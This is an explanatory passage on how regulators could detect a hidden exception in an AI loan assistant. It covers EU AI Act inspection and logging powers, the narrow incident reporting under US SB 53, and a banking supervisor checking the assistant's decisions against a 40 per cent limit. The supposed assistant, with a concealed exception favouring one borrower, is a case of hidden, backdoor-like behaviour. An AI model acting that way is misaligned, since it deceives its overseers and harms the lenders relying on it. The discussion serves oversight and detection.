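The European Commission has broad powers to inspect general-purpose AI models. Articles 91 and 92 of the AI Act let it demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and request access to the model through an API or other technical means, including its source code. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can use its evaluation powers to check whether a company is complying with the Act or to investigate large-scale risks, so a hidden exception that favours one borrower might not be enough to start an inspection.

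The Act also requires "high-risk" systems to log events automatically and their providers to report serious incidents, as Dehghantanha and Homayoun explain. These logs and reports would be very useful to an investigator, but the EU has postponed the high-risk rules until at least December 2027. The list of high-risk uses includes assessing people's creditworthiness, so an assistant that handles only companies' loans may not be covered.

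In the United States, SB 53 requires the largest developers to report "critical safety incidents". Goyal and colleagues say the term is defined narrowly, around death, injury and catastrophic risk. Even the Hugging Face break-in did not qualify, so a hidden exception in a loan assistant almost certainly would not either. Some federal bills would require audits of the leading AI companies.

A regulator that already supervises the customer may therefore be more useful than one that supervises the laboratory. Without any special power over AI, a banking supervisor could ask for the loan assistant's decisions and check them against the 40 per cent limit, much as SEC examiners applied a pricing rule at UBS.
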